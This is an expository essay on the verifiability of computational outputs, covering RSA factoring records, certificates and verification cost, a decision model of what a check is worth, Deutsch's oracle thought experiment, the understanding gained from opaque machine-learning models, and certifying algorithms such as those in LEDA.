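# Verifiability as a measure of the value of computational outputs, and its limits

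## What it means to check an output, and what a check is worth

An output of a computation is verifiable when its recipient can establish that it is correct without trusting whoever or whatever produced it. The prime factors of a large number are verifiable because anyone can multiply them together and compare the product with the original number, whereas a machine's one-word answer to a hard question usually is not. Complexity theorists, philosophers of science, mathematicians and economists have all had reason to ask how much verifiability matters. The natural first answer is that it matters a lot, and that an output is worth more when its recipient can check it.

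An *output* is anything a computation delivers to its receiver, such as an answer, a prediction, a proof, a program or a text. The *source* is the program, machine, model or organisation that produces outputs, and its *reliability* is the share of its outputs, of a given kind and under given conditions, that are correct. The *verifier* is the person or procedure that decides whether to accept an output as correct. The verifier checks the output against a *specification*, a statement of what counts as correct.

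### The factors and the bare "yes"

In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X, followed by the words "divides RSA-260". According to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, RSA-260 is one of the challenge numbers that the company RSA Security published in 1991. Each is the product of two large secret primes, and the widely used RSA encryption scheme depends on how hard it is to recover the primes from such a product.

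Checking Lu's claim takes one division. A product of two primes has no divisors except those primes, 1 and itself, so a 130-digit number that divides RSA-260 must be one of the two primes. Cook's *New RSA number factored* gives both factors, and a reader can begin checking them by hand. They end in 581 and 379, and 581 × 379 = 220,199, so their product must end in 199, as RSA-260 does. Multiplying the full factors by the school method takes about 130 × 130, or 16,900, one-digit multiplications, which a computer finishes in far less than a second.

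Finding the factors was another matter. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a report in Slovak, gives the computation as about 4,900 GPU-days, the equivalent of 350 graphics processors running for a fortnight, and Lu's own estimate of the price as roughly $414,000. For RSA-250, which fell in 2020, CARAMBA, a French research group, reported about 2,700 core-years of work on ordinary processors. (RSA-260 is no longer the largest number on the list with public factors. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* reports that Stephen Weis, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, factored the larger RSA-896 the same month.)

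The time, money, computation or expertise needed to check an output is its *verification cost*. The difference between that and what it takes to produce the output, whichever is larger, is the *asymmetry of verification*. For factoring, where an answer can be checked by multiplying the factors, the difference is enormous, and there is some reason to think it doesn't just reflect the limits of present software. Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares how the number of steps grows for multiplication and for factoring. Multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps by the school method, while the fastest known method of factoring an n-digit number takes around 2 to the power n^(1/3), which outgrows every fixed power of n. Nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible. Factoring, Sudoku and jigsaw puzzles all belong to the class that complexity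 theorists call NP, which consists of problems whose solutions are easy to recognise but may be very hard to find.

Suppose someone asks only whether RSA-260 has a 130-digit divisor. The answer is "yes", and Lu's number is a *certificate* (or witness), which is extra data supplied with an answer that makes the answer easy to check.

An answer can also come without a certificate. Suppose someone types the 617 digits of RSA-2048, a much larger number from the same list, into a sealed machine and asks whether the smaller of its two prime factors ends in 3. The machine prints only "yes", which may well be right. But the last digit can only be 1, 3, 7 or 9, so a machine that always printed "yes" would be right about a quarter of the time over many such numbers. On this one number, its "yes" would look the same as the "yes" of a machine that had found the factors. An *oracle* is a source that gives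 answers without an explanation or anything that lets the receiver check them.

The sealed machine is also *epistemically opaque*, meaning that its user cannot follow or survey the steps that led to the output. Opacity alone does not explain the problem, because Lu's computation was opaque too. According to Root.cz, it produced some 13.85 billion intermediate relations and ended in a matrix with about 656 million rows, more than anyone could read. Someone who has the factors can still check them without following any of those steps.

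A public example close to the bare "yes" came in late November 2026, when a developer wrote on X that one of the leading AI laboratories might have broken RSA encryption with 2,048-bit keys, and Elon Musk replied that he had "heard this from a few people". Reuters' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026) reported that the agency's cryptographers were reviewing the matter intensively, although no laboratory had publicly made the claim. There was good reason for doubt, since by Cook's estimate factoring a key of that size takes roughly ten billion times the effort of factoring RSA-260. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* explained that the paper Anthropic released on 30 November concerned other encryption schemes, not RSA. One published factor of RSA-2048 would have shown within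 a second that somebody could factor a number that large. Without one, specialists could only judge how plausible the story was. The missing factor did not refute it, because a laboratory with such a method might have kept quiet.

### Three versions of the thesis

The factors are worth more than the "yes" because the receiver can check them. People who agree with that claim may mean quite different things by it.

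On the strongest reading, verifiability is necessary for value, so an output that nobody can check is worth nothing, even if it is true. The argument is the same as for the sealed machine above. If the receiver cannot tell a correct output from a lucky guess, it is hard to see what they gain from the correct one.

On a more moderate reading, verifiability is one component of value, along with others such as accuracy and generality. If two answers were equally accurate, the checkable one would then be worth more, but the other would still have some value.

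The third possibility is that verifiability has no value of its own. Receivers want to act on correct answers, and a check is a way to tell them from wrong ones. If a receiver can be sure of an answer some other way, the check adds nothing.

The difference is clear in the case of a source that never errs and whose receiver knows this. The necessity version implies that the source's uncheckable answers are worthless, which is very hard to believe, since the receiver could act on each of them and do well every time. A defender can ask how the receiver came to know that the source never errs, if not by checking some of its outputs. That is a fair question, and estimating reliability from a track record has its own difficulties. But a defender who argues this way gives up the original claim, because the value of the source then depends on somebody having checked something at some point, and a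 particular unchecked output can still be worth a great deal.

The component version implies that even here a checkable answer would be better than the same answer without a check. One possible advantage is that a checkable answer can convince more people. Lu's digits convinced people who had never heard of him and had good reason to be suspicious, given that he credited "good old paper and pencil", whereas an oracle's answer convinces only those who already share the receiver's grounds for trusting the oracle. Someone who holds the instrumental version will reply that this is still a means to acting on correct answers, only with more people acting. The two positions are therefore closer than they look, but they still disagree about whether a check has any value once everyone who might act on the answer is already certain of it.

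### What a check can establish

"Checked" is also ambiguous. A check may show that an answer is correct, that the stated program produced it, or that the specification described what somebody wanted. Establishing one of these does not guarantee either of the others.

Dividing RSA-260 by Lu's number shows that the answer is correct, whatever method produced it, but doesn't reveal that method. Scientific American presumed that Lu had tried randomly chosen primes until one divided evenly, seemingly without AI. There are about 3 × 10^127 primes with 130 digits, too many for that method to have worked. Lu had actually used the number field sieve, the standard algorithm for numbers of this size, as Root.cz later reported, and AI coding agents had helped to implement and tune it.

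A customer who sends a program p and an input x to a cloud provider and gets back an output y often wants to know whether y = p(x), that is, whether the provider's machines ran this program on this input and returned the result. *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them* (Walfish and Blumberg, 2015) reviews the usual remedies and what each assumes. Running the job on several machines helps only if they do not all fail in the same way, but cloud providers tend to use the same hardware and software throughout. Auditing a small sample of results catches errors only if errors are fairly common. Hardware that attests to what it has run helps only if the hardware itself works properly.

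The remedy they survey at length is for the provider to return a proof of correct execution along with the output. The verifier then needs the program, the input (or a short digest of it) and the claimed output, but can assume very little about how the provider's machines might fail. In their tests, multiplying two 128 × 128 matrices directly took 3.5 milliseconds, less time than any of the systems needed to verify the result. Producing the proof took several orders of magnitude more work than the computation itself. Verification would be faster than direct computation for larger inputs, but they still called the systems of 2015 "basically toys".

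A valid proof that y = p(x) does not show that p was the right program. If an invoicing program applies the wrong tax rate and the provider runs it faithfully, the customer receives an incorrect invoice, along with proof that the program was run correctly.

The specification can also be wrong. A machine asked for "a number that divides RSA-260" could return 1 and pass every test of that specification, and the fault would lie with whoever forgot to exclude 1. This mistake is easy to spot in a five-word specification but is a serious worry in long ones, and mathematicians who write proofs for computers to check have a procedure for dealing with it.

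On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI model Claude, and it took the form of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a mathematical argument. A day later the groups that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, announced that they had full confidence in the proof. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) keeps four findings apart:

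- The statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib is the right one. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors, and dozens of people reproduced the same exported proof file from it.
- The theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement and not some weaker cousin. Two independent tools made the comparison.
- The proof is valid. Lean's official kernel, the small piece of software that tests each inference, accepted it, and so did several independently written checkers.

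Most people would call only the last of these checking a proof, and it is the one machines do best. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged 175,187 modules that compiled and passed the kernel with no rejections, and found that the main theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check rules out a proof that assumes the hard part as an extra axiom. Lean has had bugs, but as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another. The first finding instead concerns meaning. People who understood both the code and the mathematics had to judge whether a line of code expresses what Riemann conjectured.

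### Checkable and explanatory are different properties

An *explanation* is an account of why an answer holds. It may not help anyone check the answer, but it's easy to confuse explaining an answer with making it checkable because in the best cases an explanation does both.

Arranging dots in squares proves that the first n odd numbers add up to n². Three dots placed in an L around a single dot make a 2 × 2 square, five more around that make a 3 × 3 square, and each new L needs two more dots than the last. Anyone can check this argument, and whoever does also learns why the claim is true.

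Alpöge's proof can be checked, but so far it doesn't explain why the result is true. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, on the computer's acceptance of the code: "Does that mean I understand it? Not yet." He contrasts this with reading a paper line by line, after which one should know why the result is true. Whether an output explains something depends on the reader, and mathematicians may yet extract an explanation from the proof's 17 million lines. Tom's Hardware wrote in December that nobody had verified this proof or the year's other AI-assisted ones. For the Riemann proof, that is wrong if "verified" means that the proof is valid, but much closer to the truth if it means that human mathematicians have worked through the argument.

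An output can be explanatory without being checkable. Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan, predicting that the applicant would default because her earnings halved last year and rent takes most of what is left. The bank can confirm the earnings and the rent, but not the prediction, because it refused the loan and will never see whether she would have repaid it. The clarity of the explanation doesn't show that the prediction is right, since the explanation would be just as clear if she would have repaid in full.

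The sealed machine's "yes" is neither checkable nor explanatory.

An explanation gives the receiver reasons to examine for faults. Examining them fully checks the claim about odd numbers, where the reasons are the proof, but only partly checks the loan decision, where it would reveal a false income figure but not a false prediction. The physicist David Deutsch argues that explanations are worth having for their own sake, using a thought experiment about a machine that predicts the result of every experiment and explains none. That is a separate question from whether explanations help with checking.

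### A model of what a check is worth

The instrumental version of the thesis is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose that an output is right with probability p. Acting on it gains B if it is right and loses L if it is wrong. Declining to act gives 0, so B and L count gains and losses relative to doing nothing. A receiver who cannot check will act only if the average result is better than nothing, and the unchecked output is worth

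max(0, pB − (1 − p)L).

Acting beats declining when p is greater than L/(B + L).

Now add a perfect check that costs c. The receiver pays c every time, acts when the output passes and declines when it fails. Wrong outputs then do no harm, and the value is

pB − c.

Let B = 100 and L = 500, so a mistake loses five times what a success gains. The break-even reliability is 5/6, or about 0.83. At p = 0.9, the output is worth 90 − 50 = 40 unchecked and 90 − c with a perfect check, so the check is worth using if c is less than 50. At p = 0.999, the unchecked output is worth 99.9 − 0.5 = 99.4, so a perfect check can add at most 0.5.

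| p | L | Value unchecked | Value with a perfect check, before its cost | Most the check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 40 | 90 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 50,000 | 49.9 | 99.9 | 50 |

(B = 100 throughout.)

The check is worth 50 at both p = 0.9 and p = 0.5. At 0.9 the receiver would have acted anyway, and the check prevents losses. At 0.5 the receiver would have thrown every output away, and the check lets them use the correct half. With these stakes, a perfect check is worth most, about 83, at the break-even point, where a receiver without a check has no reason to prefer acting to not acting. In the bottom row, the source is right 999 times in 1,000, but the check is worth as much as it was for the source that erred one time in ten, because the loss has risen from 500 to 50,000.

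Real verifiers make two kinds of error. *False acceptance* is passing a wrong output, and *false rejection* is refusing a right one. Multiplying only the last three digits of two proposed factors is a check with a little of the former: a wrong candidate ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 would get through about one time in 400. Write a for the probability that the verifier passes an output that is wrong, and r for the probability that it refuses one that is right. If the receiver acts on whatever passes, the value becomes

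p(1 − r)B − (1 − p)aL − c.

With p = 0.9, a = 0.2 and r = 0, this comes to 90 − 10 − c, or 80 − c. The imperfect check is worth up to 40, compared with 50 for the perfect one, so missing a fifth of all errors reduces the check's value by a fifth.

That result depends on the source being fairly good. With the same verifier and a source with p = 0.1, the value is 10 − 90 − c, which is below zero even if c is zero. The verifier receives so many wrong outputs that the fifth it accepts do more harm than the right ones do good, and the receiver would do better to decline everything. False rejections can make a check harmful when the source is very good. At p = 0.999, a verifier that catches every error but rejects one right answer in a hundred lowers the value from 99.4 with no check to about 98.9, even with c = 0.

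The model assumes that the receiver knows p, that the source does not change its outputs to suit the verifier, and that all value comes from acting. The last assumption builds in the instrumental version of the thesis, so the model cannot be evidence for that version over the other two. It shows only that, under these assumptions, the worth of checking depends on the reliability of the source and on the stakes.

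## What an explanation adds to a correct answer

If a source never made mistakes and its receiver knew this, checking its answers would reveal no errors. In *The Theory of Everything*, the first chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*, David Deutsch argues that even such a source could not replace scientific theories, because it would explain nothing. His argument defends explanation and has less bearing on checking than it seems to.

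### Deutsch's oracle

Deutsch imagines that an extraterrestrial scientist visits Earth and leaves behind an "oracle", a device that predicts the outcome of any possible experiment but provides no explanations. If theories were only tools for prediction, the oracle would make them unnecessary, except as entertainment. Deutsch then asks how people would use it.

The oracle takes a description of an experiment and returns the result, so engineers who wanted an interstellar spaceship would have to design one themselves and enter the design, along with the details of a test flight. If the oracle predicted that the ship would explode on take-off, the prediction would not show them how to prevent the explosion. They would have to work out what might cause it, which would require understanding how the ship was supposed to work. Scientists would likewise need a theory and a way to test it before the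 oracle could predict the result.

Deutsch concludes that the oracle would replace some experiments but not theories. It would save the cost of laboratories and particle accelerators, and test pilots could stay on the ground in simulators. Many experiments would still have to be carried out, because describing them accurately enough for the oracle would take too long. He adds that the physical world is already an oracle of this kind, since it gives the result of any experiment people manage to carry out, without an explanation.

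Deutsch concedes that in weather forecasting, a purely predictive oracle might satisfy people almost as well as a theory. But that would strictly hold only if the forecasts were complete and perfect. Real forecasts are neither, and forecasters make up for this by explaining how they reached them. Two forecasters may both predict wind tomorrow, one because of a nearby area of high pressure and the other because of a distant hurricane. Deutsch would take more precautions if the reason were the hurricane.

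### What a certificate would change

Deutsch stipulates that the oracle is always right, so there is no doubt for a certificate to remove. If each prediction came with a short proof that anyone could verify in a second, the engineers would be no surer than before that their ship would explode, and no closer to preventing it. The thought experiment therefore supports the claim that explained outputs are worth more than unexplained ones, but not the claim that checkable outputs are worth more than uncheckable ones.

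Checkability starts to matter when the oracle can be wrong. Suppose it misjudges 1% of safe designs and 1% of unsafe ones, and engineers submit 10,000 designs, of which 100 are safe. It will pass 99 of the safe designs and 99 of the 9,900 unsafe ones, so half the ships it passes will explode. The engineers could find out which by flying them, but the oracle was meant to make test flights unnecessary. A certificate would separate the safe designs from the unsafe ones without a flight. An explanation might also help, for instance by revealing that a prediction had left out a fuel line, but it might equally well sound sensible in all 198 cases.

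Deutsch gives explanation a role in checking only in the passage on weather, where he allows the predictions to be imperfect and notes that a forecaster's explanation helps people judge how reliable the forecast is. Everything he writes about the spaceship would hold even if nobody needed to doubt the oracle.

### The instrumentalist reply

Deutsch argues against *instrumentalism*, the view that a scientific theory is only an instrument for making predictions. As an example, he cites the physicist Steven Weinberg, who wrote that the important thing is to predict the images on astronomers' photographic plates and that "it simply doesn't matter" whether we ascribe them to gravitational fields or to curved space and time. Deutsch (1998), in *A new fabric of reality?*, finds the same attitude in the Inquisition, which did not object to Galileo using Copernicus's theory to predict what astronomers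 would see but forced him to renounce the claim that the Earth really moves.

An instrumentalist can accept most of the spaceship story and answer that successful prediction is all we should require of a theory. The engineers can break even the question of why the ship explodes into further predictions. Suppose the ship has 40 components, exactly one of them is faulty, and the engineers have a sound spare for each. They ask the oracle what would happen if they replaced 20 of them. If the ship would still explode, the fault is among the other 20; otherwise, it is among the 20 they asked about. By halving the remaining candidates each time, they find the faulty component in at most six queries, without asking for an explanation. So Deutsch is too quick to say that the oracle could not help them prevent the explosion.

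The procedure does depend on knowing that the ship is made of parts that can fail separately, and what a working spare part would be. The oracle did not supply that knowledge. But the instrumentalist can say that the engineers value even this knowledge only for the predictions it leads to.

The remaining disagreement is about the purpose of science rather than about what is useful. Deutsch holds that the purpose is to explain the world, and that theories make predictions along the way, much as a spaceship burns fuel on the way to delivering its payload. The oracle story cannot establish this, because everything the engineers lack in it is something they need in order to build spaceships. It shows only that explanation is valuable as a means. Someone who would want to know what gravity is even if nothing practical depended on it has a different reason to care about explanation, one that the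 instrumentalist doesn't recognise.

### Searching instead of understanding

A more practical reply is to automate the part that Deutsch leaves to people. A machine could generate designs and submit each one to the oracle until the oracle predicts a successful flight. The engineers would then have a working ship that none of them understood.

Whether this is feasible depends on how many designs there are. Suppose a design consists of separate choices, such as the fuel or the nozzle shape, each with four options.

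| Choices | Possible designs | Time to try all, at one query a second | Time to try all, at a billion queries a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | 17 minutes | about a microsecond |
| 10 | about 1 million | 12 days | about a millisecond |
| 30 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 37 billion years | 37 years |
| 50 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^22 years | 4 × 10^13 years |

The search reply is right with ten choices, but with fifty, search is hopeless if only one design works. That is the worst case. If one design in a thousand flies, random guessing will find one after about 1,000 queries on average, however many designs there are. Search is also quick when the results show which of two failures came closer to working and each choice affects performance independently of the rest. The search can then settle one choice at a time. For 30 choices, this takes one query for a starting design and three for the alternatives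 at each choice, or 91 in total. In real machines the choices are seldom independent, since a more powerful engine, for example, may need a stronger frame.

A theory can shorten the search enough to make it practical. If the engineers understand enough to settle 20 of the 30 choices in advance, about a million designs remain, and a search that would have taken 37 billion years takes 12 days. Deutsch's claim that the oracle's usefulness would *always* depend on people devising explanatory theories seems too strong, but it is nearly true for large problems with few solutions.

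The same trade-off comes up in *Deutsch and Yudkowsky on scientific explanation*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong. The participants debate Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible computer program and discards those that fail to reproduce the data. One writes that no other predictor could be more general or use its data better, but that Solomonoff induction achieves this by "totally exploding the computational budget".

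The oracle's mistakes also matter more when a machine searches by testing every design. If one design in a million works and the oracle wrongly passes 1% of the rest, it will pass about 10,000 failures for every success. The same error rate is much less of a problem for a team that tests only a handful of designs it has good reason to believe in.

### What explanations are good for

Philosophers and scientists usually say that explanations help people extend knowledge to new cases, correct errors, and choose among untested theories.

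Extension is the least clear-cut of these, because a formula can do it too. Deutsch notes that a formula for the positions of the planets covers infinitely many cases that are not in the astronomical archives, yet in his view it expresses no more understanding than the archives do. The formula gives no indication of when it will stop working. The two wind forecasts differ in this way, since they agree about tomorrow but give different grounds for expecting what comes after.

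Kukita (2021), in *What are explanations worth in science?*, attributes the value of simple, general theories to how easily they carry knowledge from one subject or group of people to another. Mathematics has many examples. A *group* is a collection of objects with an operation that obeys a few rules, and mathematicians can prove from those rules alone that each object has only one inverse. Anyone who notices that the integers under addition obey the rules then knows, without a new proof, that each integer x has only one negative, −x.

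Kukita also describes the processing of cassava, a root that is poisonous until it has gone through a long series of steps. I take this as evidence against overstating the value of explanation, because communities pass the technique on by imitation, as a recipe, without needing to explain why it works.

A cook who has to skip a step or wants to treat a different root would be better off knowing which steps remove the poison and how.

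The engineers needed a repair after the predicted explosion, and Deutsch's 1998 article gives a similar example from medicine. With extraordinary luck, doctors may cure a disease with a medicine whose mechanism nobody knows, but they will need an explanation to eradicate the disease. He goes on to call predictions by themselves "useless", which seems wrong when the medicine cures people.

His argument about untested theories is better. Anyone could test the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold, but nobody does, because it doesn't explain how the cure would work. Infinitely many theories like it fit everything observed so far, so scientists could never test them all. An instrumentalist might say that we can ignore this one because remedies picked at random rarely work, but that reason applies equally to every untested remedy, so it doesn't help researchers decide which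 to try first.

Even a test of the grass cure would require some explanation. Colds clear up on their own, so a patient's recovery proves little unless the experimenter knows what else could have caused it. Deutsch (2016) argues more generally that a testable theory must at least explain why a given experiment counts as a test, including which variables could confound the result, and he infers that "strictly explanationless predictions cannot exist". Checking a prediction about the world therefore requires some prior understanding of the world, whereas the factors of RSA-260 can be checked by multiplying them.

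### Understanding from opaque models

Scientists now make many predictions with deep neural networks, which are programs that adjust millions of numerical weights to fit data. Even their designers cannot fully follow how they work. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) observes that philosophers tend to be pessimistic about doing science with such models, while scientists are optimistic. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart (2025) describes the pessimists as reasoning that a model can help people understand something only if they understand the model.

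The philosopher Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, disagrees. She thinks the usual obstacle to understanding is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it models. She starts with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard and a coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated, which shows how mild preferences *could* segregate a city (a how-possibly explanation). To show that they actually did (a how-actually explanation), researchers needed evidence about why people move house. Knowing the programming language or the path of each coin would not have helped.

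She then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

- One classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or healthy. Doctors already have extensive evidence linking the look of a mole to cancer, so the model can add to their understanding.
- Deep patient, a model from Mount Sinai, predicts diseases from medical records. Its developers analysed 76,214 patients and 78 medical problems, and it improved predictive accuracy by 15%. But it did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups. That suggests it was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests, and the link to the causes of disease remains uncertain.
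- The last guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Shown five pictures of each person, it scored 91% for men and 83% for women at telling which of two people was gay. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although the model also picked up grooming and photographic conventions, which have nothing to do with hormones.

Sullivan argues that because the three models are equally opaque, something other than opacity must explain why people can learn more from some than from others. She makes an exception for a complete black box, where people know only the inputs and outputs. Deutsch's oracle is such a box, so she can agree with him about the oracle and still defend neural networks, whose training and general design people know.

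Sullivan's comparison is good evidence that a model's link to the world matters. It is weaker evidence that opacity doesn't matter, because she holds opacity constant and so doesn't show what a more transparent model would have added. Establishing the link can also require examining the model itself. Sullivan mentions a classifier that distinguished dogs from wolves by the snow in the background. Researchers can detect this fault with maps of the parts of a picture the model relied on. In such cases, learning about the model is hard to separate from learning about its link to the world.

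She anticipates another worry, that the explanation comes entirely from the outside evidence and not from the model. She replies that even after surveys have confirmed a population's preferences, Schelling's model still explains why those preferences would lead to segregation. This is convincing for Schelling's model, whose mechanism anyone can follow, but less so for deep patient, which does not show its users a mechanism to confirm.

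Jensen (2026) raises a similar objection in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*. She argues that Sullivan overstates how much machine-learning models explain, and that the obstacle is *mechanism uncertainty*, meaning that the model has found a real dependency in the data but nobody knows what causes it. On her account these are phenomenological models, which capture a regularity without explaining it. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, blood flow increases while people perform a cognitive task, but the increase does not explain how they perform it. Jensen's diagnosis seems to fit deep patient better than Sullivan's, since the model came from real patients' records and its link to them was never as speculative as the link between coins and households.

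A separate dispute is over whether a neural network represents anything at all. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) makes the sceptical case that some of a network's weights may have no meaning, in which case scientists could not reason from its structure to the structure of the world. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, replies that scientists learn from highly idealised toy models even though those don't resemble their targets either. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that networks often achieve a kind of understanding themselves, because they track real regularities and predict reliably. He still thinks this understanding falls short of the scientific ideal, partly because it does little to unify different phenomena. Beisbart argues that whether the models provide understanding depends on what "providing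 understanding" means and on how people use them.

Many programs add an explanation of a model afterwards, for example by listing the features that most influenced a prediction. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfect explanation of a perfectly reliable model would not show how the phenomenon works. Reliability is whether the model's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness is whether the explanation matches the model. Neither tests whether the model produces its predictions by the same process that produces the phenomenon.

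Two machines can compute the sum of the first n odd numbers in different ways. The first adds the numbers up, and the second squares n. They always give the same answer, and a faithful account of the second machine would be that it multiplies n by itself. Someone who used that account to explain how the first machine worked would be wrong. To correct the mistake, they would have to examine the first machine, because making the account of the second more accurate or faithful wouldn't help.

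Oh and Jin accept that reliability is enough for prediction, and that an explained model can suggest hypotheses if other evidence supports them. Their view limits Sullivan's position more than it refutes it, since she also looks for the relevant evidence outside the model.

### Satisfying and false

An explanation can satisfy its audience and still be wrong. Weinberg, whom Kukita quotes, wrote that "the explanations that make us happy never are certain". Newton's theory explained the planets' motions by a force of gravity and predicted them almost as accurately as Einstein's does. If Einstein was right that gravity is the curvature of space and time, Newton's explanation was false, however well it satisfied the people who used it.

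McCormick (2026) argues in *Position* that the danger is greatest with the kind of data machine learning handles best, where scientists have many indirect measurements. Many incompatible mechanisms fit such data about equally well, so neither accurate predictions nor a coherent explanation is enough to show that a mechanism is the right one.

Suppose hospital records show that patients who take a certain drug are more likely to develop a disease. The drug may cause the disease, or doctors may be prescribing it for the disease's early symptoms. Both explanations are easy to follow, and a model that predicts the disease from prescriptions would be equally accurate under either. A trial that gave the drug to patients at random could distinguish between them. Without one, a hospital that found the first explanation more satisfying might withdraw a harmless drug.

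## How an answer can carry a proof that is cheap to check

A certificate has a narrower purpose than an explanation. If it passes a correct check, the answer that came with it is right, whereas the hospital's explanation of the drug could satisfy everyone who read it and still be false. Factoring is an unusually easy case because the factors are both the answer and its certificate. For other questions, somebody has to invent a certificate. Where nobody has managed to, the verifier can sometimes test the answer with random numbers or by questioning the source.

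### Programs that justify their answers

A conventional program takes an input x and returns an output y. A *certifying algorithm* returns y along with a witness w. A much simpler program, the *checker*, then reads x, y and w and accepts only if w proves that y is the correct output for x.

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) introduces the idea with a question about graphs. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with lines, called edges, joining some pairs of them. The question is whether it is possible to colour every node red or green so that each edge joins a red node to a green one.

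Suppose a host wants to know whether some guests can be seated at two tables, one red and one green. An edge between two guests means that they have quarrelled and can't share a table. Ann has quarrelled with Bob, Bob with Cat, Cat with Dan, and Dan with Ann. The answer is "yes", and the witness is a seating plan with Ann and Cat at the red table and Bob and Dan at the green one. The host can check it against the four quarrels. Then Eve, who has quarrelled with Ann and Bob, arrives. The answer becomes "no", and the witness is the cycle Ann–Bob–Eve–Ann. If Ann sits at the red table, Bob must sit at the green one, so Eve must sit at the red one, but she can't share a table with Ann. The host can check this without considering Cat or Dan. Any cycle with an odd number of edges leads to the same contradiction.

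A small change to the standard algorithm produces both kinds of witness. The algorithm colours one node red, its neighbours green, their uncoloured neighbours red and so on, and records the neighbour from which it reached each node. Then it checks every edge. If every edge joins nodes of different colours, the colouring is the witness. If an edge joins two nodes of the same colour, the algorithm follows the record back from both until the trails meet. Because the two nodes have the same colour, the trails together contain an even number of edges, so adding the edge between the nodes completes an odd cycle. When the algorithm starts from Ann in the five-guest example, that edge is Bob–Eve.

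The host only needs to understand why an odd cycle rules out a seating plan. The programmer also needs to know the converse, that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle, to be sure that the algorithm can always find a witness.

A conventional program's bare "yes" or "no" can be informative even without a proof. If the program is right about 99 graphs in 100, its "no" gives the host a good reason to look for a third table. McConnell and colleagues believe that the bare answer gives no additional information about the graph. This treats verifiability as necessary for value, which is too strong. Their argument from what happens to real software is stronger.

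### The bug in the planarity test

LEDA is a software library for graph and geometry problems. In 1991 its developers added a test of whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without edges crossing. The test used a well-known algorithm whose correctness was not in doubt, and the developers had tried their code on a small number of graphs. In 1993 a researcher sent the project's leaders, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, a drawing without crossings of a graph that the test had classified as non-planar. They needed some days to find the mistake in the code. Mehlhorn, Neumann and Schmidt write in *Certifying 3-Edge-Connectivity* that the bug had survived two years of intensive use.

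The program already supplied a planar embedding whenever it answered "planar", so users could check those answers. The bug affected "non-planar" answers, which came without a proof that users could check. The researcher's drawing was a certificate that the program was wrong.

Kuratowski's theorem provides the missing witness. Every non-planar graph contains one of two small graphs, perhaps with extra nodes along the edges. One has five nodes, all joined to each other. The other has two groups of three nodes, with each node joined to all three in the other group. A simple way to find the witness is to go through the edges and delete each one whose removal leaves the graph non-planar. The remaining edges form the witness.

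To accept it, the user has to see why nobody could draw the small graph without crossings. Euler's formula states that in any connected drawing without crossings, nodes + faces = edges + 2, where the faces are the regions of the paper, including the outside. Five nodes, each joined to all the others, have 10 edges, so a drawing would need 7 faces. But each face has at least three edges around it and each edge borders at most two faces, so 10 edges allow at most 6 faces (20/3, rounded down).

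Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a program should justify its answers in a way its user can easily check, and they rebuilt much of LEDA on that principle. One benefit is that every run becomes a test, because a checker works on any input. Ordinary testing compares outputs with answers that somebody already knows, which limits it to a small set of inputs for hard problems. However, a bug may corrupt the witness and leave the answer intact, in which case the checker rejects the answer and the user has to discard it even though it is correct.

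The 2010 survey goes further and claims that only certifying algorithms are satisfactory for complex tasks. It supports this with more than a hundred known examples and a theorem that every deterministic program has a certifying version that is at most a constant factor slower. The theorem is less helpful than it sounds because its construction is artificial and it assumes that somebody has already proved the program correct in a formal system, which programmers usually can't do. Mehlhorn admits in the lecture slides *Certifying Algorithms* that he still believes the opposite should be true, but that he could prove the theorem for every formalisation he tried.

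### Why some "no" answers have no short certificate

Two-colouring, planarity and factoring all have short witnesses for both "yes" and "no" answers. For example, RSA-260 has no 100-digit divisor, and its two 130-digit factors prove this once fast tests have shown that both are prime.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates, meaning that the certificate's length and the time needed to check it grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. coNP is the corresponding class for "no" answers. The questions about two-colouring, planarity and divisors belong to both classes.

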